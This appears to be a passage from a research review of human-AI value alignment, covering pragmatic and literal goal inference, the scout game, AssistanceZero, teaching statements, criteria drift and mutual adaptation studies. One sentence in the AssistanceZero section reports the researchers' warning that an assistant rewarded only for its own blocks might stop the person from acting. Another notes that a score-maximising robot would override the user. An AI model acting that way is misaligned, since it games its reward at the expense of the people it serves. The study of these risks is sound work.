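They call the pragmatic machine a "pedagogic robot". The proof is short. The literal machine is by definition the best response to a literal user, and the pragmatic machine is the best response to a pedagogic user. Replacing the literal machine with a pragmatic one therefore cannot help when the user is literal. A pedagogic user is by definition at least as good a partner for the literal machine as a literal user is. So mistaking a literal user for a teacher can never turn out better than mistaking a teacher for a literal user.

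Suppose the assistant in the worked example must book the user's next trip, and that a right booking is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −3, and asking first is worth 0. It should then book without asking only if it is more than 75% sure. The literal machine is never that sure, so it always asks and scores 0 with either kind of user. The pragmatic machine always books. With a pedagogic user, it is right 78% of the time and gains 0.11 on average. With a literal user, it is right only 65% of the time and loses 0.40 on average, almost four times what it gains with a pedagogic user.

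Malik and colleagues had already crossed the robot's assumptions with the user's actual behaviour in simulation. These are the shares of meals they got right with robots that expected a fully rational user:

| Simulated user | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects a literal user |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, fully rational | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% |
| Literal, fully rational | 74% | 70% |
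| Literal, noisy | 36% | 38% |

In this task, the user's behavior mattered far more than the robot's interpretation of it. When the user taught, the literal robot did as well as the pragmatic one. The small differences between the columns may be noise. For example, when users are literal and rational, a robot with the correct model of them cannot really do worse than one with the wrong model.

#### What happened with human data

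Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on data from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot inferred the tile values slightly less accurately than the literal robot, which the theorem does not predict. The difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot showed no sign of the advantage it should have had.

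One explanation is that some of the people asked to teach were not really teaching. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of them. (For people who were just doing the task, the literal model was the better fit for 90%.) When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so people must have differed from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan give these unknown differences as the main reason to prefer a literal robot.

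A model of the user can be better at predicting what people do and yet worse for inferring what they want. A robot given a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's actions much better than with either model alone, but its inferences about their goals did not improve. In a separate example, nine observed choices come from two types of person. One model makes those choices four times as probable as a second model does, but when Bayes' rule is used to infer the types from the choices, it gives the correct types a lower probability.

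That example depends partly on assuming at the start that both types are equally common, although one accounts for six of the nine choices. With the correct proportions, the better predictor would also be the better guide to the person's type. But when models are imperfect, the better predictor still may not be the better guide. A model may predict well because it captures habits that everyone shares, such as clicking on the first flight in the list, which are no evidence of how much a particular user cares about time.

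One small pilot study, by Malik and colleagues, provides evidence on the other side. Twelve people cooked with both kinds of simulated robot after being told which one expected to be taught. The pragmatic robot did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic robot. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. Ten of the participants had a technical background, and telling them all which robot expected to be taught removed the uncertainty that worried Milli and Dragan.

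### Working out the goal in one round

The case for pragmatic machines has since found new support in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They begin with a limit on literal inference. Suppose there are two possible goals, and the user takes an action that is among the best for both. If the user's true goal has k equally good actions and the rival goal has m, and if the machine started with belief b in the true goal, then a literal machine's belief in the true goal approaches

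m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

as it assumes an ever more rational user. This is always below 1. The machine can't get past this ceiling by assuming that the user makes fewer mistakes, because a perfect literal user with the rival goal might have done the same thing.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac demonstrate this with a block-building task. A user and a robot have built a tower two blocks high, and each will add one more block, starting with the user. The low shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The user therefore has only one good first move for the low shape, a side block (k = 1), and two for the tall shape (m = 2).

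Suppose the user wants the low shape but the robot initially gives it a probability of 20%. If the user puts a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the low shape rises to at most 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%, so it puts a block on top and builds the tall shape. If the user starts with the top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term because nothing the user does can get them the low shape. The robot is incorrigible in this way whenever its initial belief in the low shape is below one third.

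A pragmatic robot can avoid this problem. It imagines a user dealing with a slightly unreliable literal robot. Seeing a side block makes that literal robot a little more likely to add another side block, which would spoil the tall shape. A user who wants the tall shape and thinks ahead will therefore start with the top block, so a side block must mean the user wants the low shape. If the user is perfectly rational, the pragmatic robot becomes certain of this after a single move, whatever it believed at first.

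#### How special are these games?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning solves the whole game if the game is "action-separable". This means that each goal has a set of best signals that are not best for any other goal, and that the pair can signal the goal and still do as well as if the robot had known it from the start. Solving such a game is about as easy as planning with a known goal.

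These conditions are restrictive. If no two goals can share a signal, the user needs at least as many distinct actions as there are goals. A choice among three flights can distinguish at most three possible weights on time, but real weights vary continuously. The office-supplies game from the previous section also fails the other condition, because a person who makes one of each item to teach the robot gives up a little reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the games where a signal only narrows down the goals.

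The proof also assumes perfectly rational players, for whom a tiny difference between two actions is enough to make a signal reliable. Real users may not notice such a small difference. Under the formulas for the block task, with β = 5 for the user and β = 1 for the imagined robot, a side block raises the robot's belief in the low shape from 20% to 71%, which is enough for the robot to do the right thing. If the belief starts at 1%, the same block raises it only to about 2%, and the user's β would have to be around 270 for the belief to pass 50%. The test was a calculation with two goals and two relevant actions, and no people took part.

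Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also reply to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the user does, and so gives the user more control, even when its model of the user is inaccurate. The block task supports part of this argument. The table shows how often the user and robot build the right shape if 20% of users want the low one and all parties are perfectly consistent.

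| | Literal user | Pedagogic user |
|---|---|---|
| Literal machine | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic machine | 60% | 100% |

Users who want the low shape never get it from the literal machine but always get it from the pragmatic one, even if they are literal themselves, because a side block is their only sensible move. But literal users who want the tall shape start with a side block half the time, and the pragmatic machine then builds the wrong shape. The pragmatic machine therefore gives the minority more control while taking some from literal users in the majority, who do not know that it treats their first move as a sign of what they want.

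One-round solutions are attractive because they offer certainty, but that certainty also makes misunderstandings worse. Wang and colleagues proved that when two parties start from slightly different assumptions, the mismatch grows as each concentrates more on its single best signal or interpretation. In the limit, their codes may not match at all. In the researchers' simulations, reasoning that continued until it settled tolerated these differences better than one-step reasoning. But this only helps when both parties are reasoning about each other, and a user who is just booking a flight isn't reasoning about the machine.

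Milli and Dragan suggest working instead on machines that are easier for people to teach. A simple machine that interprets people literally may learn better than a sophisticated one if its users can predict what it will conclude. Malik and colleagues' simulations also suggest this, since nearly all of the gain came from users who taught, but those users knew exactly how the robot would interpret them.

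## What happened when two-way alignment was built and tested with people?

Ordinary users do not know how a machine will interpret their actions, and simulations cannot show how well they would cope. But few studies have involved people. The 2025 review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* highlights two in which people explored or interacted with a system so that researchers could assess alignment, and calls for more. Yuan and colleagues' robot scout experiment seems to be the most complete test of the two-way process, because they tracked both the value gap and the picture gap while people played.

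### The Scout Exploration Game

One person, the commander, directs three robot scouts across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the top left. Each tile stays hidden until a scout comes close enough. The mission has four competing goals: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting gold.

The game gives the commander a weight for each goal, and the weights add up to 100%. Yuan and colleagues used seven sets of weights. Four had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except gold. The scouts never see the weights and start by assuming 25% for each goal. The commander cannot move the scouts or see the terrain directly, so neither side can do the job alone.

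In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. A scout follows an accepted route as far as the terrain allows. If the commander rejects a route, the scout plans a new one from the updated estimate and follows it without needing approval. Otherwise, the commander could in effect steer the scouts by rejecting routes until the right one came up. A typical game had about 16 rounds of feedback.

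### How the scouts learn from a yes or a no

The scouts share one estimate of the commander's weights, written here as w, a list of four numbers. For each proposed route i they make two forecasts. One, f(i), describes how the team would do on the four goals with that route in its plan, and the other, f(¬i), how it would do without it. The scouts then assume that the commander makes a noisily rational choice between the two:

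P(accept i) = exp(β₁ · w·f(i)) / [exp(β₁ · w·f(i)) + exp(β₁ · w·f(¬i))]

Here w·f(i) is the forecast scored by the weights in w, and β₁ is the consistency parameter that earlier sections called β. Once the commander has answered, the scouts shift their estimate in the direction that makes the answers more probable:

w ← w + η · g(m)

Here m is the three answers together, g(m) is the direction in which their log-probability rises fastest, and η is the step size. An accepted route contributes β₁ · (1 − P) · (f(i) − f(¬i)) to g(m), and a rejected route contributes −β₁ · P · (f(i) − f(¬i)). So the lower the probability the scouts assigned to an answer, the further that answer moves the estimate.

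So far the scouts are literal machines. Yuan and colleagues add a pragmatic step, which they adapted from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), a method for learners that take their teacher's intentions into account. The scouts now assume that the commander favours answers that would bring a literal scout close to the true weights w*:

q(m) ∝ exp(−β₂ · ‖w + η · g(m) − w*‖²)

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, and the scouts simulate the literal update for each combination. Since they do not know w*, they use the result of the literal update as a stand-in. The complete update is

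w ← w + η · g(m) + 2β₂η² · (g(m) − E[g(m′)])

where E[g(m′)] is the average of g over the eight combinations, weighted by q. The last term pushes the estimate away from where the commander's other possible answers would have taken it. Finally, the scouts adjust the weights so that they stay positive and add up to 1.

A made-up example with a single scout shows the size of the effect. Compared with plans that leave it out, the scout's route would gain 0.6 on time, lose 0.4 on gold and leave the other goals unchanged. With β₁ = 5, β₂ = 10, η = 0.05 and all weights starting at 0.25, the scout estimates a 56% chance that the commander will accept. If the commander rejects the route, a literal scout lowers its weight on time to 0.17 and raises its weight on gold to 0.31. A pragmatic scout moves them further, to about 0.12 and 0.36. With one proposal, the pragmatic step only enlarges the literal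 one, but with three it also changes how much each answer counts.

The larger step makes sense only if the commander chooses answers in order to teach. Every group in the experiment played with pragmatic scouts, so the experiment could not test whether this part of the method helped.

### Why the scouts propose the plan they think best

Yuan and colleagues' scouts propose the plan that scores best on their current estimate of the commander's weights. If all three proposed routes ignore suspicious devices and the commander's weights put devices first, the commander can see that the estimate is wrong and reject the routes. A machine designed only to learn fast would instead make the proposal with the greatest expected information, which is usually the one it is least sure about. Yuan and colleagues point out that a run of such proposals would make the scouts look unreliable and give the commander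 a distorted picture of what they had learned.

This policy gives up some information per question to keep the user's picture accurate. It can also leave mistakes undiscovered, because the commander will accept a route that suits both the true weights and a mistaken estimate. The experiment did not include scouts that asked the most informative question, so it did not test the case for proposing the best plan, which rests on argument.

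### Three groups that differed only in explanations

Students took part for course credit. Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups, which all played with the same learning algorithm.

The proposal-only group saw each route on the map with a plain description. The brief-explanation group also read one sentence on the route's main benefit, for example that it ranked in the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. The full-explanation group read about drawbacks as well, such as giving up exploration and gold to save time, and could follow how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

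After each round, players rated how satisfied they were with the proposals and explanations. The program that wrote the explanations used these ratings to choose among sentence templates, and it shortened messages when repeating them. The ratings could change the wording, but the content always came from the scouts' actual plans and estimate.

After every two proposals, Yuan and colleagues measured the picture gap by asking players to set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. The scouts did not see these answers. Every five rounds, players also said how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was.

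### What the scouts learned and what the players understood

For both gaps, Yuan and colleagues compared rankings of the four goals. Their measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that the two rankings put, on average, 75% of the six pairs of goals in the same order. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 70% and 0.2 to 60%.

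| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did the scouts' estimate improve during the game? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the players' picture of it improve? | No | Yes | Yes |
| When the players' picture settled | – | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
| Average playing time | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |

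The scouts' estimate settled after about a quarter of the game, or roughly four rounds of feedback. It was clearly better in the two groups with explanations than in the group without, but did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations. However, from the middle of the game onwards, players with full explanations understood the estimate more accurately than either of the other groups. Brief explanations gave a detectable advantage over none only at the end.

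Players who saw only proposals understood the scouts' estimate no better at the end than at the start, even though every proposal was the scouts' best guess and the scouts were learning a little. Watching a machine act on its estimate was evidently not enough for these players to work out the estimate.

A settled estimate can still be wrong. In the best group, the scouts still had about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Even when the order is correct, the estimated weights can be far from the true ones. Suppose the true weights are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the scouts estimate 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but scouts with that estimate would often make detours that the commander doesn't want.

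### Did a better picture make for better teaching?

Yuan and colleagues interpret the results as a loop in which explanations show people what the scouts currently believe, people then give better feedback, and the scouts learn more. The results support the second step, better feedback, less strongly than the other two.

Full explanations gave players a better understanding than brief ones, but the scouts did not clearly benefit from it. The groups already differed in how well the scouts were learning a quarter of the way through the game, while differences in the players' understanding became significant only at the halfway point. Explanations therefore seem to have improved the feedback before they measurably improved the players' understanding, although the experiment may have missed a small early improvement because it had only a few slider answers per player at that stage.

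A likely explanation is that even a brief sentence helps the player judge the route itself. A player who mainly wants gold can reject a route described as good for saving time without knowing what weights the scouts are using. Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest that, with only eight possible combinations of answers, a player may find the best one with a limited understanding of the scouts. They also suggest that following a map and three scouts left players no attention for the extra detail.

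If coarse feedback was the limiting factor, an accurate picture might be more useful to users who can say or show what is wrong. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which shares one researcher with the scout study, describes a household robot that learned from spoken or written instructions and from the adjustments people make in daily life, including unintentional ones. Such feedback can convey far more information than three yes-or-no answers.

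Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues note that the scouts were guaranteed to reach the destination and unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so players had little reason to distrust them. The result is still a little worrying, because players who had learned nothing about the scouts' estimate did not trust them detectably less. In a task where a wrong estimate had serious consequences, those players might have failed to step in when they should have.

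### How far the scout results reach

The game gave the commanders their weights, displayed them on the screen throughout, and never changed them, so the commanders did not have to work out what they wanted. This made it possible to measure the value gap exactly, which is rarely possible with people's own values. It also removed the two difficulties from the first section: preferences that people discover along the way and values that change.

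The explanations were truthful by design, and the players had no reason to doubt them, so the experiment did not test what happens when a machine's description of its own estimate is wrong. The slider questions may also have influenced the players, since someone who has to guess the scouts' weights every couple of rounds is likely to pay more attention to them than someone using a product.

The selection of participants is another reason for caution. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, 19 failed attention checks during the game. Yuan and colleagues then removed outliers and analysed the remaining 135, 45 in each group. They classed people as outliers if their alignment results were unusually low or high at any stage of the game. This is a common statistical rule, but it excludes people based on the outcome being studied. Some of those excluded may have had scouts that badly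 misunderstood them, and a designer would particularly want to know about those cases.

The experiment also did not show that alignment made the missions more successful. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance to later work.

### A larger game, with help as the measure

*AssistanceZero* measures how much an assistant helps, but not the user's understanding of the assistant. The researchers created a game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, in which a person and an assistant build a house together. Only the person sees the plan of the house, which appears as a transparent overlay. Each location in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid can hold one of ten types of block, counting air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players get +1 when either one places or removes a block correctly and −1 when either does so wrongly.

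#### Predicting the goal before acting on it

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this game. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house are wrong, so it loses points whenever it builds, and the PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built 7% of the house. Some of these versions were scored only on the assistant's own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

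Their own method, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and the score, but here the score depends on a hidden plan and the next position depends on what the person does. A neural network therefore predicts both the person's next action and the type of block that belongs at each location. To evaluate a move, the search averages the reward over the possible goals:

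R̂ = Σ R(s, h, a; θ) · p(θ | history)

The symbols have the same meaning as in the assistance game. Here θ is the plan of the house, and the sum is over all possible plans. The assistant can therefore dig a foundation early, when many plans share it, and leave the decorations until it knows more.

#### Choosing a simulated person to train with

The assistant needed a simulated human partner for training. One candidate approximated noisily rational choice. It predicted real people's moves poorly and built far too fast, finishing 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Another learned by imitation from 18 recorded sessions with five people. It predicted moves well but built too slowly, finishing 41% in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. The researchers chose a partner that combined imitation with planning, which finished 75% in ten minutes. Assistants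 trained with partners based on reward alone did worst when paired with other simulated people, so the usual formula for noisy rationality may be a poor guide to how people behave in long tasks.

#### Results in simulation and with people

The researchers compared their assistant with two others. The first was a pretrained assistant that predicted what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident, much like a code completion tool. The second was the same assistant fine-tuned to imitate an expert human helper, as developers train a language model before RLHF.

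| Assistant | Share of house built by the assistant | Actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Pretrained | 2% | 240 |
| Fine-tuned | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

This is a large difference, but it does not show that assistance games beat RLHF. The researchers did not train a full RLHF assistant, because raters would have struggled to judge whether one step left was more helpful than one step up. The fine-tuned assistant also had only nine sessions with an expert helper to learn from.

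Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They did not know which helper was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others of the same kind.

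These results are only indirect evidence about the value gap. An assistant that builds a quarter of the right house must have inferred much of the plan, but the human study did not measure how close its estimate was. The researchers also asked people whether the assistant had understood their intentions. They did not compare the answers with what it had inferred, so the study did not measure the picture gap. Because the assistant did not explain itself, users could learn what it had understood only from what it built.

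### Can users read the machine's estimate from its behaviour?

In Fisac and colleagues' cooking model, the user knows what the robot currently believes. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead simulate a user who has to infer the robot's belief from its actions. The user keeps 100 guesses about what the robot believes. After each round, the user updates every guess as the robot would update its own belief, gives more weight to guesses that predicted the robot's latest action, and drops the unlikely ones. This standard technique is called a particle filter. The user then chooses actions that should teach a robot with the estimated belief.

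Li and colleagues measured both gaps, but only in simulation. In a cooking game and a game about collecting rewards on a grid, their method gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the user's values than three existing methods did. They also varied β, the consistency of the user's choices. At β = 0.5, the choices were so erratic that neither gap closed. The picture gap closed after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. The robot's final estimate of the user's values was better at β = 5 than at β = 10, although the user's picture was accurate in both cases, so a user can know exactly what the robot believes even when those beliefs are partly wrong.

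Li and colleagues guess that very rational users are worse at producing instructive actions. This is surprising because, in their model, a more rational user should be better at choosing actions with long-term benefits, including teaching. Each result is also an average of only ten runs.

The robot is limited too, because it cannot observe the user's estimate of its belief and assumes that estimate is already correct when it interprets an action. Early on, when the user is most likely to be mistaken, it will misread actions that the user chose to correct a belief the robot does not hold.

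Even 80 steps is five times the number of rounds in a typical scout game, and a person is unlikely to track 100 hypotheses. The scout players who saw only proposals made no progress at this kind of inference. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, found a similar difficulty with a real robot arm. Twelve people taught it to carry a mug while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people. Earlier demonstrations had left the robot unsure how far to stay from people in the first task and from the laptop in the second. Participants gave three more demonstrations of each task under each of three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after the robot had named the requirement it was unsure about.

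Only naming the requirement improved the robot's behaviour, raising its quality by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. Watching the robot was no better than no guidance. The participants knew all four requirements and received a reminder before each condition, so they only needed to know which one the robot had missed.

Better demonstrations explain only part of the advantage. Once the robot has named a requirement, it can assume that the person is attending to it and give the new demonstrations more weight on that point. In the main comparison, Merker and colleagues used this weighting only where the robot had given an explanation, and they made sure that the robot always named the right requirement. In a separate simulation, the robot had to find the requirement itself. It looked for features that varied widely between demonstrations, which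 usually worked better than asking about features at random. The study with people measured the value gap but not how well participants understood the robot.

### Choosing what to tell the user

Players in the scout game took about ten minutes longer with full explanations than with brief ones, so it matters what a machine chooses to explain. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, propose that it should say whatever best corrects the user's beliefs about it. They study a robot with several teachers. For example, one family member might teach the robot where the cup goes while another is away. The second, not knowing the robot has already learned this, wastes a lesson teaching it again.

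Mirenzi and Admoni measure how outdated the picture is in bits. If R is the set of reward functions that the robot still considers possible, and Rᵀ the larger set that the teacher thinks it considers possible, then

D = log₂(size of Rᵀ / size of R)

Suppose the robot has narrowed the possibilities to an eighth of the original set, but the teacher thinks half remain, so D = 2. A lesson that the teacher expects to cut the remaining possibilities to a quarter (2 bits of information) may rule out only reward functions that the robot has already rejected. In general, a lesson can provide up to D bits less information than the teacher expects. This result holds only if the answers are error-free and the teacher's picture of what the robot has ruled out is out of date but not otherwise wrong.

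Before each teaching turn, the robot shows the teacher two arrangements and marks the one it believes is preferred. It considers only comparisons that agree with everything it currently believes, and picks the one that would rule out the most possibilities the teacher wrongly thinks are still open. A simpler robot states its average belief, regardless of what the teacher already knows.

In simulations with four alternating teachers, the number of rounds needed grew in proportion to the number of features in the reward function. With 20 features, teachers with a perfect picture needed about 16 rounds, and teachers with outdated pictures needed about 22. Targeted statements reduced the 22 rounds to about 19, closing about half the gap, but statements of the average belief did not help with 20 features. A robot that chose its own questions without a teacher needed about 32 rounds, so even teachers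 with outdated pictures helped.

The effects were much smaller with people. Mirenzi and Admoni asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final estimate was better when it made targeted statements than when it made none or stated its average belief. The larger difference, between targeted statements and none, was 0.30 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 62% of people would do better with targeted statements than with none.

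The final estimate also reflects what the simulated teacher taught. When only the improvement during people's own turns is counted, targeted statements still beat no statements, but their advantage over statements of the average belief was small and not statistically significant. This leaves some doubt about whether it was worth modelling what each person already knew. The robot could not observe that knowledge, so it had to assume that people updated their picture of it exactly as it would have in their place. Mirenzi and Admoni report how close the robot came to the right arrangement, which measures the value gap, but not how accurate people's pictures of the robot became.

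## How do people adjust to a machine that is learning from them?

People adjust to a machine in ways that models such as Mirenzi and Admoni's leave out. They revise the standards they judge by, change how they report a preference, and sometimes drop their own plan in favour of the machine's. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as two or more parties changing their behaviour or mental models at the same time while working together. This definition includes changes that aren't improvements, so each kind of adjustment needs to be examined separately.

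### Standards that change during grading

People who grade a machine's output often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen some of it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) describes a study of nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The task they were given required a model to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. EvalGen suggests criteria, and the user can edit them and mark sample outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the version of each check that agrees best with those marks.

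Users changed their grading criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

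The added criteria resemble the preferences in *ACCORD* that form only when a relevant fact comes up. With the proper nouns, the two participants may have realised that they never wanted the strict rule, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Shankar and colleagues describe the participants as reinterpreting criteria to better fit the model's behaviour, which suggests the second explanation, but the study could not distinguish between the two.

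A machine that assumes fixed standards will misread a user whose standards change. Suppose a user grades 20 similar outputs, each with one entity that isn't a proper noun, rejecting the first ten under a strict rule and accepting the last ten under a relaxed one. If the machine pools these grades and assumes noisily rational choice, it will infer from the 50% acceptance rate that the user is indifferent. In fact, the user had a firm opinion about each output but changed the rule halfway through.

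Giving more weight to recent marks would help in this example, but not always. One participant twice mentioned marking an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, so these later marks reflected a standard the participant no longer held.

The participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs people saw, and a new model or prompt will produce different outputs. The study can't decide the question, because it had only nine participants and most of them worked on a task the researchers had chosen. Someone who had graded thousands of outputs from their own product might change their criteria much less.

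### Giving feedback in the form the machine expects

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people express their preferences without changing the reward function behind those preferences. They studied choices between short stretches of behaviour, such as two routes through a game. To learn from these choices, a machine has to assume what people base them on.

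The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards within each stretch, which gives its partial return. Another possibility is that they judge how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available, which is called regret. For a stretch of behaviour,

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

where V*(sₜ) is the best total reward obtainable from the state at step t, and Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the best total still obtainable after taking action aₜ there. Either measure can go into the formula for noisily rational choice, with regret counting against a route.

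In the researchers' game, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the best possible total is 45. One route goes straight towards the goal for three moves, while the other goes directly away from it for three moves and picks up two coins.

| | Straight route | Coin route |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −1 |
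| Best total still possible | 45 | 41 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 12% | 88% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 98% | 2% |

If people judge by regret but the machine assumes they judge by partial return, it will wrongly learn that people dislike coins. People will prefer the straight route, and since both routes take three moves, the machine can attribute that preference only to the coins.

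Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught all participants the points system, so the true reward function was known and the same for everyone. They then tried several ways to bring participants' answers closer to one measure or the other.

| Intervention | People per group | Answers moved towards the intended measure? | Better reward function learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the measure next to each route | 39–43 | Yes, for both | Yes, for both |
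| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes, for both | For regret only |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | For partial return only | Yes, for both |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Significantly for partial return only | Yes, for both |

Showing people the measure works well but is impractical, because calculating it requires the reward function that the machine has yet to learn. Rewording the question is much easier. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making.

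This wording can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people consider expected outcomes moved their answers significantly towards regret instead. The groups were also small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

People who learned to calculate regret in one game did not apply it detectably more in the next. The training may also have tired them, since they reported more difficulty concentrating than people who had learned partial return. Untrained people's answers in the second game fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return, so training people to use partial return meant teaching them a less natural way of judging.

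Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that it may be worth changing how people express their preferences, because even a perfect description of human judgement could be too complicated to learn from efficiently. In their experiments, however, the researchers told participants what to value. When people have their own preferences, it would be harder to change how they express them without also changing which preferences they express. For example, a traveller asked which itinerary reflects better decision-making may choose the one that seems sensible, even if they would enjoy the other more.

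Some people adjust their feedback without being prompted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms they thought it should have. The pragmatic machines described earlier might misinterpret this kind of teaching, because they treat feedback as an attempt to teach them what the user wants, not what the user thinks they should learn.

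### Switching to the robot's plan

People can also keep the same goal but let the machine decide how to reach it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot may have information the person lacks, for example that one of two bottles is too heavy to pick up first.

In their model, the person and the robot each follow a plan. The person works out the robot's plan from its last few actions and forgets anything earlier. If the two plans differ, the person either switches or carries on:

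P(switch to the robot's plan) = α

P(keep own plan) = 1 − α

Nikolaidis and colleagues call the number α adaptability. It ranges from 0, for a person who never gives way, to 1, for a person who switches at the first disagreement. In the experiment, the model's memory covered only one step, because most people who changed their minds did so in response to the robot's previous action.

The robot has to infer α. Suppose it starts by treating values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, so its average estimate of α is 0.5. If the person keeps their own plan after a clear disagreement, Bayes' rule lowers the average to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. If the person instead switches at the first disagreement, the average rises to 0.75. In practice, the robot also has to infer the person's current plan, because someone pushing the joystick forward could be heading for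 either bottle.

#### When does the robot give way?

When a person uses a joystick, only the robot's actions move the arm. A robot that maximised task performance alone would therefore ignore the person and take the bottle it considered better. To prevent this, Nikolaidis and colleagues penalised the robot for disagreeing with the person. It earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, but lost up to 0.32 for each step in which it seemed to be following a different plan from the person's.

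In a rough calculation, the person takes 1/α steps on average to switch if the robot insists. At a penalty of 0.32 points per step, the disagreement lowers the score by about 0.32/α points. The better bottle is worth only one extra point, so in a task long enough for the person to switch, insisting raises the score overall only if α is above about 0.32. If the penalty were 0.1, insisting would raise the score whenever α was above 0.1.

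The robot's deference thus depends on a number its designers chose, not on evidence that the person might be right. Its ranking of the bottles is fixed. In an assistance game, a person's refusal would instead be evidence about which bottle is better for them.

#### Three robots and two bottles

In the experiment, 51 people each used the arm three times to clear two bottles from a table. They said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the robot's better option. One group worked with a robot that always went for the better bottle, another with a robot that only followed the user, and a third with the mutually adapting robot.

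| | Fixed robot | Mutually adapting robot | Robot that only follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Users who switched to the better bottle at least once | – | 12 | 2 |
| Average score, from 10 to 11 | 11 | In between | At most about 10.1 |
| Trust | Significantly lower than for the mutual robot | 3.94 out of 5 | Not significantly different from the mutual robot |

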